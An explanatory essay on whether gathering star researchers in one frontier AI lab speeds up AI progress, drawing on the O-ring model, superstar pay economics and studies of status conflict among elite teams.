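# Whether Gathering Elite Researchers in One Lab Speeds Up Frontier AI

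## What the question means and how to tell an answer

Since 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have competed for a small pool of researchers with very large pay offers. In July of that year, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put Meta's top offers at more than $100 million for the first year. Individual ability explains part of these offers, but the case for them is often about bringing the researchers together. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on an earnings call that the company was building "an elite, talent-dense team" (Meta, 2025). The question is whether such a group produces more than its members would have produced apart and, if so, whether AI as a whole advances faster as a result.

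A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A star is a researcher whose past output or reputation is far above that of most colleagues. Researchers who study stars choose different cut-offs. *Never Too Much* (Long, Graf and Bilalić, 2024), a study of European football, tried six, from the best 35% of a league's players down to the best 10%. AI companies compete for a much smaller share of their field. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese business-press report of September 2026, quotes a headhunter's estimate that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort, the long first stage of building a model. Findings about teams full of top-third athletes may not apply to a lab full of researchers this rare.

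Talent density is the share of an organisation's staff who are stars. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained why it matters by comparing two imaginary companies in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). One has 100 people, all very able and committed to the company's mission. The other has 1,000, of whom 200 are just as able and committed and 800 are random employees of big technology firms. The larger company has twice as many stars, but a density of 20% rather than 100%, and Amodei would still choose the smaller one. He argued that able people inspire and trust one another when everyone around them is able, whereas a large mixed company needs processes and guardrails, and someone has to settle its political battles. This is mostly a claim that dilution by 800 ordinary colleagues can harm a company more than 100 extra stars help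 it. It could be true even if stars did not improve each other's work.

A group's output is superadditive when its members produce more together than they would separately. If two researchers would each write five good papers a year in separate labs, but write thirteen between them in one lab, the extra three come from the gathering. An advocate of gathering has to show that there is such a surplus, not just that the total is large.

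### Four patterns of returns

Suppose a star researcher working apart from other stars produces 10 units of research a year, and a team hires stars one at a time. The invented totals below show four ways the team's output could change as it grows.

| Stars in the team | Rising returns | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Outright harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
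| 3 | 36 | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| 4 | 52 | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| 5 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 15 |

With rising returns, each star adds more than the one before, so the second adds 12 units and the fifth adds 18. With constant returns, the fifth star adds as much as the first, and gathering neither helps nor hurts. With diminishing returns, the fifth star adds only 2 units. In the last column, the fourth star lowers the total from 22 to 20 and the fifth lowers it again, so the team would do better without them.

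Of the four, only rising returns make the group superadditive, with five stars producing 70 units together and 50 apart. Real cases could well be mixed. If a team's total output ran 10, 26, 38, 46 as it grew from one star to four, the group of four would be superadditive (46 against 40), but the fourth star would add only 8, less than the 10 that person would have produced elsewhere. A lab's group can therefore produce more than its members would separately, even when the next star would do more good elsewhere.

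People in this debate often confuse diminishing returns with harm. *The Too-Much-Talent Effect* (Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues, 2014) argued from sports data that the benefits of more talent first shrink and then turn into harm as coordination suffers. In Big Think's *Why successful leaders are wary of the “too much talent effect”*, writers from the Center for Creative Leadership, a management research and training organisation, use the same name for a point at which extra stars bring "diminishing returns". A manager could conclude that a fifth star would do harm, when the claim was only that a fifth would do less good than a fourth.

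The same mistake can occur in a statistical analysis. *Never Too Much* (Gula, Vaci and colleagues, 2021) re-examined professional basketball, one of the sports in the 2014 study, and found that the benefits of talent shrank but never turned negative. It objected to the parabola that the earlier study had fitted, because a rising parabola that flattens must eventually turn down, whether or not any real team's performance does.

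The diminishing column in the table has this problem. The formula 11*n* − *n*², where *n* is the number of stars, reproduces all five totals. It also gives 30 units for six stars and 28 for seven, which implies that a sixth star adds nothing and a seventh reduces output, although the column contains no team of six or seven. The logarithmic curve 10 + 12.6 ln *n* also comes within one unit of every total, but it gives about 34.5 units for seven stars and never turns down. With ordinary noise in the data, nobody could choose between the two curves from five points, and doing so would require data on teams with more stars.

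Diminishing returns affect how much a lab should offer its next hire, while harm is a reason to stop hiring. Diminishing returns are more serious for AI research as a whole, because a star who adds 2 units in one place might have added 10 in another.

### Teams, labs and the field

A team is a few people who work on the same problem day to day. A lab is hundreds or thousands of people in many teams. The field is all the labs, plus universities and anyone else who contributes. An answer for one level may not hold for the others.

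Zuckerberg told investors on the call that many hundreds or thousands of people can productively improve Instagram or the advertising system, because each can run tests without having the whole system in mind. For research on superintelligence, which Meta defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". His claim is about a single team, but a frontier lab is much larger than that. Anthropic had nearly 1,000 staff when Amodei gave his interview. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that it spent that amount on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per person per month. Those figures imply a staff of about 5,300, who cannot all be stars in any useful sense of the word.

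Five stars who quarrel over one project may do very well on five separate projects, so harm to a team need not mean harm to the lab, which can reassign its people. Conversely, a superb team may take computing power and good engineers from other teams, in which case its output overstates the lab's gain. It also matters whether a star joins the existing staff or replaces someone, because an AI lab can grow, while a basketball roster has a limited number of places.

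For the field the sum has more terms, because a researcher who joins one lab has usually left another. Over the past year nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the unit of ByteDance that builds its foundation models, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). An observer who counted only what Tencent gained would mistake a transfer for an advance. The accounting rule is:

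change in total progress = gain at the destination − loss at the origin ± change in spillovers

The hiring lab's gain is everything it produces because of the hire, including any improvement in the work of the newcomer's colleagues. The old employer's loss is everything it fails to produce because of the departure. This loss can exceed the leaver's own work because, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) pointed out, frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

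Spillovers are knowledge produced in one organisation that benefits another without payment. A researcher's move between labs can increase or reduce them. 华尔街见闻 describes how researchers carry training "recipes" with them, meaning the model size, the data mix, the training route and the tricks that worked. As these recipes spread, no lab stays ahead for long and the whole industry becomes capable of more. But a researcher who leaves a lab that publishes for one that keeps its results secret reduces spillovers, because their later work goes unpublished.

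Know-how that a recruit brings is part of the destination lab's gain, so also recording it as a spillover would count it twice. The answer also depends heavily on what "progress" means. A lab that acquires a rival's recipe may release a far better model next time even though the field has learned nothing new. If progress means new results, catching up counts only to the extent that the lab then produces new results of its own.

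In an invented example, Lab A already has many star researchers and produces 100 units a year, while Lab B produces 60. A hires a star away from B, but A's output rises only to 108 because its researchers already compete for the same chips. B's output falls to 48, because it loses the 9 units the star would have produced and another 3 when a project stalls. B used to publish the star's work and A does not, so everyone else produces 2 fewer units. The field's total output changes by 8 − 12 − 2 = −6 units a year.

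Lab A nonetheless increased its lead over B from 40 units to 60 while doing only 8 more units of work. Someone who watched only Lab A would conclude that AI research had sped up in a year when the field as a whole had slowed down.

The rule does not favour either answer. If B had been short of computing power and A had plenty, the same researcher might have added 20 units at A, and the field would have gained 6. The move also usually affects more than two labs. If B hires a replacement from Lab C, part of the loss moves to C. If B instead trains a physicist who had never worked on AI (Anthropic hired many physicists in its early days), the field has one more researcher and may recover some of what it lost.

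### Why the presence of stars proves little

We can't infer that famous researchers put a lab in the lead just because the leading labs employ them. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) comes close to this inference. It credits AI's advances to elite researchers and concludes that the rivalry between American and Chinese models is "essentially a proxy competition for talent".

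Star researchers choose labs that already have many advantages. Zuckerberg said that people were excited to join Meta because it had all the ingredients for building leading models, including "unparalleled compute". Axios reported that top researchers say they care about access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds, and that some want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing. Success, money and chips would attract stars even if stars made no difference to output. If the output of ten labs depended only on their chips, and stars joined the labs with the most chips, a survey of the ten would show a strong link between stars and output, even though hiring stars would not raise any lab's output.

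Reputation adds to the problem because researchers become known for having worked at a lab when it built a celebrated model, so the label "star" partly reflects where someone has worked. The bias can also run the other way. A lab that has fallen behind may be the most willing to pay for famous recruits, and a comparison made soon after they join would make them look useless.

Better evidence compares the change in a lab's output after star researchers arrive or leave with the change over the same period at labs with similar computing power. This evidence is stronger still when the researchers moved for reasons unrelated to the lab's performance. Even a clean result measures the effect on one lab, which is only one term of the accounting rule. Conclusions about the whole field also require measuring the effects on the lab at the other end of the move and on everyone else.

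There are three competing views. The first is that gathering elite researchers in one lab multiplies output, because they improve each other's work and a dense group wastes less effort on managing itself. The second is that too many elite researchers harm a team, because they fight over rank and coordinate badly. The third is that spreading them across labs is as good or better, because each adds more where such researchers are scarce, and useful ideas travel between labs anyway.

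## The case for gathering the best researchers together

The best-known formal argument for putting able people together comes from development economics. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models products that depend on many tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin the result. The name refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold at launch.

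Each worker in the model has a skill *q* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A *q* of 0.9 could mean a 90% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 10% chance of ruining the product. Leaving out capital, a product with *n* tasks has the expected value:

expected value = full value × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

In a simple example, four researchers work in two pairs, and their chances of avoiding an error are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Each pair's work is worth 1 if neither member errs and nothing otherwise. If the two best work together, the pairs produce 0.81 and 0.25 on average, or 1.06 in total. If each strong researcher works with a weak one, both pairs produce 0.45, or 0.90 in total. Pairing researchers of equal skill therefore raises total output by 18%, although nobody has become more skilled. For two researchers with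 chance *a* and two with chance *b*, the gain is (*a* − *b*)², which here is 0.16.

In the model, the lab with the best staff would also bid the most for the next star, because replacing a 0.5 researcher with a 0.9 researcher adds 0.36 if the remaining colleague is a 0.9, but only 0.20 if the colleague is a 0.5. If a star leaves a mixed pair to join another star, and a weaker researcher goes the other way, the destination gains 0.36 and the origin loses 0.20, so the field as a whole gains 0.16. This is a stronger claim than Amodei's preference for an undiluted company, because gathering still comes out ahead after subtracting the loss to everyone else.

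Workers do seem to sort themselves in roughly this way. *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill* (Kremer and Maskin, 1996) reported that as wage inequality grew in the United States, Britain and France, high- and low-skill workers increasingly worked at separate firms. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that rising industry pay coincided with greater sorting of AI researchers into large, established firms. But those firms also have the most computing power, which itself attracts researchers.

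### How far AI research resembles the O-ring model

A large training run has some of the fragility that Kremer described. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that during the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a rare bug in a routine that adds numbers caused silent errors that took engineers extensive work to isolate.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a fault in more detail, from the training of SmolLM3, a small open language model. The team had split the model across chips, and a faulty line of code gave each part the same random seed, the number from which a program generates a model's starting values. The usual measure of training progress looked fine. But after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens (fragments of text), tests showed the model doing worse than a predecessor little more than half its size had done at the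 same stage. The error had cancelled the benefits of the larger model and better data, so the team started the training again from the beginning.

In other respects the episode doesn't fit the model. The flawed SmolLM3 still learned, the team found the bug within a day of noticing the gap, and the restart discarded only about a tenth of the planned training. Many faults don't require a restart. For example, Hugging Face kept a spare machine loaded with the training data and swapped it in whenever another machine failed.

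In a variant of Kremer's model, work passes through stages and workers can discard defective items along the way. The best workers then belong at the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. By this logic, a lab needs its most reliable people on the final, most expensive training run, but it doesn't need a star at every earlier step. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job to Kremer's theory, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Small test runs that a lab can cheaply check and repeat may be closer to this kind.

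A more serious difficulty is that much research is a search for things nobody has found, and a failed attempt doesn't spoil a successful one. Kremer noted that the result reverses when one worker is a backup for another, as with two pilots in a cockpit. Suppose each pair of researchers works on a problem that only one of them has to solve, and their chances of success are independent.

| Pairing | Both must succeed | One success is enough |
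|---|---|---|
| Best together (0.9 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.5) | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 |
| Mixed (0.9 with 0.5, twice) | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 |

Mixing is now better by the same 0.16, because a second star adds little to a problem that the first would probably have solved alone. The O-ring model therefore supports gathering stars for work in which everyone's part has to succeed, such as a final training run. Advocates need a different argument for gathering them to search for new ideas.

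### The superstar effect

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why the best people in some occupations earn far more than people who are nearly as good. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, applies his idea to frontier labs. Rosen's superstar effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and a larger quantity of work is a poor substitute for higher quality. Film actors meet both conditions, and those at the 90th percentile of pay earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor. A truck driver can do only one job at a time, and the same ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

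AI researchers meet the first condition because OpenAI serves ChatGPT's almost one billion users with a handful of models, so one improvement can reach all of them. They meet the second because labs are short of computing power for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. If experiments are this scarce, it matters a great deal who chooses them. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments. The LessWrong forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher with good taste learns more from the same number of chips.

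Epoch AI illustrates the point with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, while a "merely very good" one gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much because they arrive at the same two insights, so the lab would have to hire the star to get the third.

The example depends on the very good researchers having the same blind spots. If two of them learned different things from the same ten experiments, the lab could have up to four insights, one more than the star provides. Epoch AI answers that taste is hard to parallelise, meaning people can't produce more of it by working side by side. That is plausible if the missing insight requires deeper intuition than either of them has, but less so if they just know different parts of the field.

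### Why high pay doesn't prove a hundredfold researcher

Salaries may be a poor measure of how much star researchers differ from others in ability. Epoch AI puts the pay of the most sought-after researchers at more than $30 million a year, about 600 times the roughly $50,000 a postdoc earns. If ability differed by anything like this much, gathering a dozen such people would transform a lab.

But Rosen's effect produces large pay gaps from small ability gaps. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, yet the top executive earns over 500% more. Company size can help explain this gap, because 0.016% of a company worth $1 trillion is $160 million. A researcher who raised such a company's value by a similar fraction could be worth a nine-figure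 offer.

Gabaix and Landier inferred the talent gap from pay and company size, assuming that companies compete freely for talent. They found that a tiny gap would be enough to explain the pay, but this doesn't prove that the best executives, or the best researchers, are only slightly better than their peers.

Changes over time also suggest that pay depends on more than ability. Akcigit and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records and found that pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. For the top 1% in universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Some of the most able academics may have moved to industry in those years, but ability at the top of industry is very unlikely to have more than tripled. The commercial value of the researchers' work and the competition for it are likelier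 explanations.

Epoch AI lists other reasons why pay might not reflect ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, so part of an offer may be payment for trade secrets. Many also manage teams, and labs may misjudge how much researcher quality matters. A lab that believes it is in a race for an enormous prize will also pay for a small improvement in its chances, even if its victory would be worth little more to society than a rival's. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly. Tests such as RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, consist of small, isolated tasks that are not much like large projects with many collaborators.

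Even if stars are only slightly better than their colleagues, gathering them can raise output substantially in Kremer's model when many tasks have to go right, because small differences in reliability compound. With two workers rated 0.99, two rated 0.95 and only two tasks per product, pairing workers of equal skill raises total output by less than 0.1% over mixed pairs. With twenty tasks per product, a team rated 0.99 throughout and a team rated 0.95 throughout produce 0.82 + 0.36 = 1.18, while two evenly mixed teams produce 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08, so grouping by skill adds about 9%.

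In the model, even a small team can have a long chain of tasks, because one person can do several. This fits Zuckerberg's preference for the smallest possible research team. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. But that would be repeating a known kind of work, and a frontier lab also has to find out what to do next.

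### What a second star adds

The superstar effect explains why a lab would pay heavily for the researcher with the best taste, but not why it would want several such researchers. In the example of the ten experiments, a second star with the same taste would only find the same three insights as the first.

Epoch AI recognises the problem in a note and points to a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares research to picking apples. Researchers search independently, and each finds new ideas in proportion to the number still undiscovered. If each researcher finds 30% of what remains and there are ten ideas within reach, the first finds 3, the second 2.1 and the third about 1.5. Each additional researcher contributes less, and the model shows no extra gain from gathering them together. Epoch AI considers the assumptions debatable, because real researchers can divide up the search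 and don't all think alike.

The case for several stars therefore rests on what they do for one another. They may exchange know-how that nobody has written down. Hugging Face points out that published reports on training mostly describe what worked and leave out the dead ends and late-night debugging. When SmolLM3's training error became unusually noisy, the team recognised the pattern from a bug it had dealt with a few years earlier and quickly found that the program was reading long documents in order without shuffling them. A team without that experience might have spent days on the problem. Kremer thought that such exchanges could explain why doctors, lawyers and academics often work alongside people of similar skill, since able people may be better at both teaching and learning. But the SmolLM3 team was helped by having seen the bug before, which does not require a star researcher.

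Colleagues can also reject weak ideas before the lab runs experiments on them. Suppose researchers propose 100 experiments, 20 of which would yield an insight, and the lab can run ten. Choosing at random would give two insights on average. If critics first rejected half of the 80 weak proposals and none of the good ones, 20 of the remaining 60 would be good, and ten experiments would give an average of 3.3 insights. If they also rejected half of the good proposals, the average would fall back to two. A group of very good researchers who criticised each other well could therefore match Epoch AI's star, and conversation costs much less than a large training experiment.

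The benefit depends on how well anyone can predict the outcome of an experiment, and in AI the predictions are often wrong. Hugging Face notes that scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv sound like ideal training data but can make small models worse. A group of excellent researchers might well have approved that idea. Researchers also need different views to criticize each other's ideas well, because a second top researcher who shares all the first one's instincts will miss the same mistakes.

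The case for gathering top researchers is most convincing when their skills differ. Epoch AI mentions that some people excel at coordinating many chips, others at research engineering and others at inventing algorithms. If a new model needs all three and a weakness in one makes the others less useful, the O-ring argument applies, and each specialist is more valuable alongside the other two. Even then, Kremer's reasoning doesn't always imply that the best people should work together. The second-best musician in a country may contribute more as a cellist in the best orchestra or as lead violinist in the second-best, depending on how much each part matters and who else is available. The same is true of a researcher who could be the third expert on algorithms at one lab or the chief scientist at another.

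### Stars attract other stars

A star might also help a lab recruit. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, studied 140 departments of evolutionary biology, which published 149,947 articles between 1980 and 2008. They compared how departments changed after hiring a star with how departments that did not hire one changed over the same period. After a star arrived, output per scientist rose by 46%. The average quality of scientists who joined later rose by more than 64%, while the scientists already there showed no net gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from better recruits.

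The effect on recruitment was strongest outside the highly ranked departments, presumably because a top department can attract good applicants without another famous researcher. If AI labs behave similarly, a lab that has fallen behind would gain more from its first famous hire than the leader would from its twentieth. The benefit should also be larger for organisations that still have places to fill, such as fast-growing frontier labs. Stars sometimes bring people with them immediately. When Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013, it also hired two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever.

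Agrawal and colleagues caution that the star may not be the cause of the better recruiting. A department that is already improving may find it easier to hire a star, and a large donation could pay for both the star and the better recruits. Several further tests gave results consistent with a real effect but couldn't rule out these explanations. They also cite stronger evidence from the economist Fabian Waldinger, who studied scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany for reasons unrelated to their departments' performance. He found that losing stars caused large falls in departmental output because the departments then struggled to recruit other successful scientists.

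A star's ability to attract recruits gives a single lab a good reason to pay more for the star than the star's own work would justify. But those recruits would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and Agrawal and colleagues interpret their results as closer to dividing a pie than to enlarging it. Attracting them speeds up AI research as a whole only if they do better work together than they would have apart, or if the star draws in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

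## The case that too many stars harm a team

Most star researchers have led a project, a team or their own company before they join a new lab. When several join the same team, they can't all keep leading. The argument against gathering them is that they will spend effort settling who ranks above whom, and the work will suffer.

Suppose four researchers who each ran model training at a previous employer are about to train one large model together, and nobody has said whose judgement counts most. Two of them disagree about the mix of training data. Whoever wins will probably also get their way next time, so both argue harder than the question deserves. A third once chose a similar mix and saw it fail, but says nothing because the others might respect them less for admitting it. The team then makes a mistake that the third researcher would have avoided if working alone, even though nobody has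 become less able.

Amodei associated political battles with large companies of mixed ability. If this argument is right, a small company made up entirely of stars can have them too.

### Disputes over rank

Bendersky and Hays (2012), in *Status Conflict in Groups*, define a status conflict as a dispute among group members about their relative rank. Status here means the respect a member receives from the others. In one of their examples, an accountant who has just become a partner jokes that he will now mentor the older partner who used to mentor him. The older man replies that a partner should be reserved and warns him about arrogance. They are disagreeing about who should defer to whom, not about accounting work.

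Earlier research had distinguished disagreements about the work (task conflict), clashes of personality or values (relationship conflict) and disagreements about who should do what (process conflict). Bendersky and Hays expected disputes over rank to be more competitive than any of these. Two people who disagree about a task can both gain from a compromise, but one person can rise in rank only if another falls. The outcome of a dispute over rank also tends to last, and colleagues become involved as allies or an audience.

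To see how often this happens, they had 25 business students in five teams record every meeting for ten weeks and copy a researcher on every team email. The teams had 259 conflicts, and 121 (47%) of them involved status. Only 27 of these were purely about status, such as an argument between two students over whose high school was better. More often, students were contesting rank while also disagreeing about the work. For example, when one team discussed whether anyone would build more apartments in a town full of empty ones, a lower-ranking student refused to give way. A higher-ranking teammate told the student to think rationally, and the student then appeared to withdraw.

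None of the five student teams had a formal leader, yet one had 50 conflicts involving status and another had 4. Groups of equals may therefore be prone to these disputes, but the disputes are far from inevitable.

Bendersky and Hays then tested whether status conflict affects group performance. They surveyed 240 working managers in 44 study groups on a part-time business degree. The managers rated on a seven-point scale how much members of their group took sides, tried to assert dominance, competed for influence and disagreed about the value of each other's contributions. Bendersky and Hays measured performance by the grade for each group's final project. The managers answered the survey before they knew their grades, so a bad grade could not have influenced their answers.

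The table gives the grades their statistical model predicts, in standard deviations above or below the average. One standard deviation was 1.36 points on a 16-point scale.

| | Little status conflict | Much status conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Little disagreement about the task | +0.07 | +0.31 |
| Much disagreement about the task | +1.75 | −0.81 |

Groups did best when they argued a lot about the work but little about status, and worst when they argued a lot about both. Groups with more status conflict also reported sharing less information, an effect that no other kind of conflict had. One benefit of gathering star researchers is that they can reject each other's weak ideas, but a team may lose that benefit if every criticism also challenges someone's status.

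However, the evidence on grades is fragile. Before statistical adjustments, status conflict and grades were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). The harm appeared only after Bendersky and Hays controlled for eight other factors, including how cooperative each group was. Cooperative groups had much less status conflict, and the effects of such closely related factors are hard to separate with only 44 groups. The same analysis implied that cooperation lowered grades. Bendersky and Hays suggest that very cooperative groups may suppress useful disagreement, but the result could also mean that the model is unreliable. The evidence from the recordings that disputes over rank occur and stifle discussion is stronger than the evidence from grades that these disputes harm the final product.

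### Star analysts on Wall Street

The students were not stars, and Bendersky and Hays did not examine which groups would quarrel most. In *Too many cooks spoil the broth*, Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein (2011) studied Wall Street equity research analysts, who have a public ranking. These analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares.

strategy+business' *The Diminishing Returns of All-star Teams* gives the details. The data ran from 1996 to 2001. A star was an analyst with a place on the All-America Research Team, which the magazine *Institutional Investor* chose each year by polling investors about more than 6,000 analysts. To measure how well a whole research department did, Groysberg and colleagues used a survey by Greenwich Associates, a research firm, which asked 3,000 clients about matters such as the number of reports, the level of service and the accuracy of estimates.

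Departments benefited from stars up to a point, after which a higher share of stars went with lower ratings. At leading firms such as Morgan Stanley, the turning point came when 44.6% of analysts were stars. At firms with less experienced and less well-regarded analysts, it came at 70%. The pattern was especially strong where the stars worked in only a few sectors. Groysberg and colleagues thought analysts with similar expertise probably integrated their work badly.

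They also controlled for individual performance, department size, specialisation and the firm's prestige. Controlling for performance means that the result in effect compares departments whose analysts perform equally well but differ in how many have the All-America title. This isolates the effect of status well, but a lab that hires a star usually gains ability too, and the comparison leaves out most of that benefit. A department could still improve by replacing a mediocre analyst with an excellent, famous one, even if it passed the turning point.

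A turning point as exact as 44.6% is probably the peak of a fitted parabola. If so, the objection that Gula and colleagues made to the basketball research applies here too, and the real ratings may have levelled off rather than fallen. The 70% figure is more doubtful because few ordinary firms can have had departments in which over 70% of analysts were among the most admired in the country. To show harm, one would have to check whether, among departments beyond the turning point, those with more stars had lower ratings.

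The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger because it does not depend on what happens beyond the peak. Returns can also diminish without conflict among stars because, as strategy+business notes, a firm with an established reputation gains little from the visibility of another famous analyst. The researchers' explanation is that stars beyond the peak compete and stop sharing information. This is plausible, but rankings and client surveys do not record how analysts treated one another.

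### Executives who could not agree

Hildreth and Anderson (2014), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, observed powerful people working together. *Failure at the top* reports their experiments with students and with executives, whom they filmed. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the executives as 158 managers from a large health-care company, at three levels of power. They worked in groups of four with colleagues of similar rank, so the four most powerful formed one group, the next four another, and so on. Each group had to agree on which of four fictional candidates to hire as the company's chief financial officer.

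Hildreth and Anderson (2016) reported in *Powerful People Underperform When They Work Together* that only 46% of the most powerful groups reached agreement, compared with 86% of the least powerful. In the recordings, the powerful groups fought more over status, paid less attention to the task and shared information less well. Hildreth told Vedantam (2016), in *Why A Group's Power Dynamics Interferes With Collaboration*, that members didn't pass on everything they knew about their own candidates.

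The sample is small. Dividing 158 managers into groups of four gives about 40 groups, or 13 or 14 at each level, and the percentages match agreement in 6 of 13 top groups and 12 of 14 groups at another level. If two more of the top groups had agreed, their rate would have been 62%. Senior executives may also differ from junior ones in other ways, such as age or experience of hiring, that make them less likely to agree.

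The student experiments address the second problem because the researchers assigned power at random. In one, some students became leaders, who judged a worker's performance and set the worker's pay. Others became workers, and a third set worked as equals. The researchers then formed new groups of three, made up of only leaders, only workers or only equals, and asked each group to design a new product. Independent judges rated the leaders' ideas the least creative. In another experiment, students given power were also less likely to reach agreement in a negotiation.

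Powerful people did better than anyone else when they worked alone or on tasks that needed little coordination. Quartz's *Powerful people are terrible at making decisions together* reports that the student leaders were more creative than other students when they worked alone on the same kind of task. The problem was therefore in how they worked together. Hildreth's explanation was that a person at the top of an organisation is used to a world in which "when you say jump, people jump", not to a room full of peers.

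These findings apply only in part to star researchers. Power is control over resources, whereas a star's standing comes from the respect of other researchers, who may never have had to obey that person. The students who received power were also no more able than the rest, so the experiments show the harm of putting leaders together but not the benefit of their extra ability. Failure to agree doesn't always mean poor judgement either, since a group that argues for longer might choose a better candidate. The product-design experiment is more troubling for advocates of gathering elite researchers because the judges rated the quality of the ideas.

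### How a lab might prevent the conflict

If the trouble comes from uncertainty about rank, a lab could settle the ranks in advance. *The Path to Glory Is Paved With Hierarchy* supports this with an experiment that used a psychological prompt to make some participants feel powerful and others powerless. On a task that required close coordination, groups with one powerful, one powerless and one neutral member did better than both groups in which everyone felt powerful and groups in which everyone felt powerless. The second comparison suggests that the problem is a lack of difference between members rather than an excess of powerful people. On a task that members could do independently, the mix made no difference. But psychologists have failed to reproduce many findings that rely on such prompts, so this one needs support from real teams.

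Evidence from real teams is less favourable to hierarchy. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) reports that hierarchy helped teams with little power, which otherwise lacked direction, but hurt management teams, where a vice president might work alongside the top executives. The research took place at a telecommunications company and a multinational financial corporation, and laboratory work confirmed the findings. *Why and how power disparity harm team performance* cites meta-analyses (which pool many earlier studies) showing that unequal power lowered team performance overall, largely through conflict. Hays, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that power differences harm teams whose members also differ greatly in status, because people hide knowledge from one another.

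These results are easier to reconcile if clear roles are treated as separate from large differences in power. The Stanford research also found that teams did better when they had clearly established who led and when members agreed on how much power each had. A lab could name one person to make the final decisions on a training run without giving that person control over everyone's pay, promotion and chips. Stars would have to accept the choice, and a researcher who joined on the promise of leading might not accept it.

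Another remedy is to hire stars with different specialties. If one is the acknowledged expert on data and another on coordinating chips, they have less reason to compete for the same position, and each knows when to defer. The Wall Street result fits this, since the harm was greatest where stars covered few sectors. The earlier argument that researchers gain most from each other when their skills differ also supports this remedy. A lab that hires five famous inventors of algorithms would give them more reason to compete and less to gain from each other.

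Sharing credit may help too, but there is less agreement on how to do it. In an interview with Stanford Social Innovation Review, the management researcher Nathanael Fast advised leaders to emphasise a common goal and draw attention away from who gets the credit, though he described this advice as untested. In Vedantam's report, Hildreth instead suggested letting each leader take the spotlight and establish their importance first, so that the group could then get down to work. *Taming the Lion* gives Hildreth's approach some support by arguing that people who feel valued are less likely to turn power into conflict. Neither approach can put everyone at the top, but researchers who feel secure may care less about ranking lower.

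The most direct solution is to give stars separate projects. In the experiments, powerful people did well when they had little need to coordinate, so five researchers who would quarrel over one model might each run a successful team. But the lab gathered them largely so that they would exchange know-how and criticise each other's ideas. If they hardly speak, the lab has paid for five good projects that could have gone ahead in different places. As a compromise, they could work on their own ideas first and meet later to criticise them, much as Fast recommended for groups of leaders.

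### What the theory predicts for an AI lab

A frontier lab does both kinds of work. In a large training run, many people's decisions depend on each other because one model can have only one architecture and one data mix. Research on new ideas requires less coordination. One team can try a new training method while another studies how to shrink models, and neither has to wait for or agree with the other.

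Status conflict should therefore do the most harm in training runs. This complicates the case for gathering elite researchers, because training runs are also where Kremer's O-ring model most favours putting the best people together. When researchers depend heavily on one another's work, reliable colleagues are more valuable, but quarrels also do more damage.

In the earlier example with two pairs of researchers, putting the two strong researchers together raised total output from 0.90 to 1.06, of which they produced 0.81. If disputes over rank reduced their output by a fifth, to about 0.65, the total would fall back to about 0.90, cancelling the benefit of gathering them. Any greater loss would make gathering them worse than mixing.

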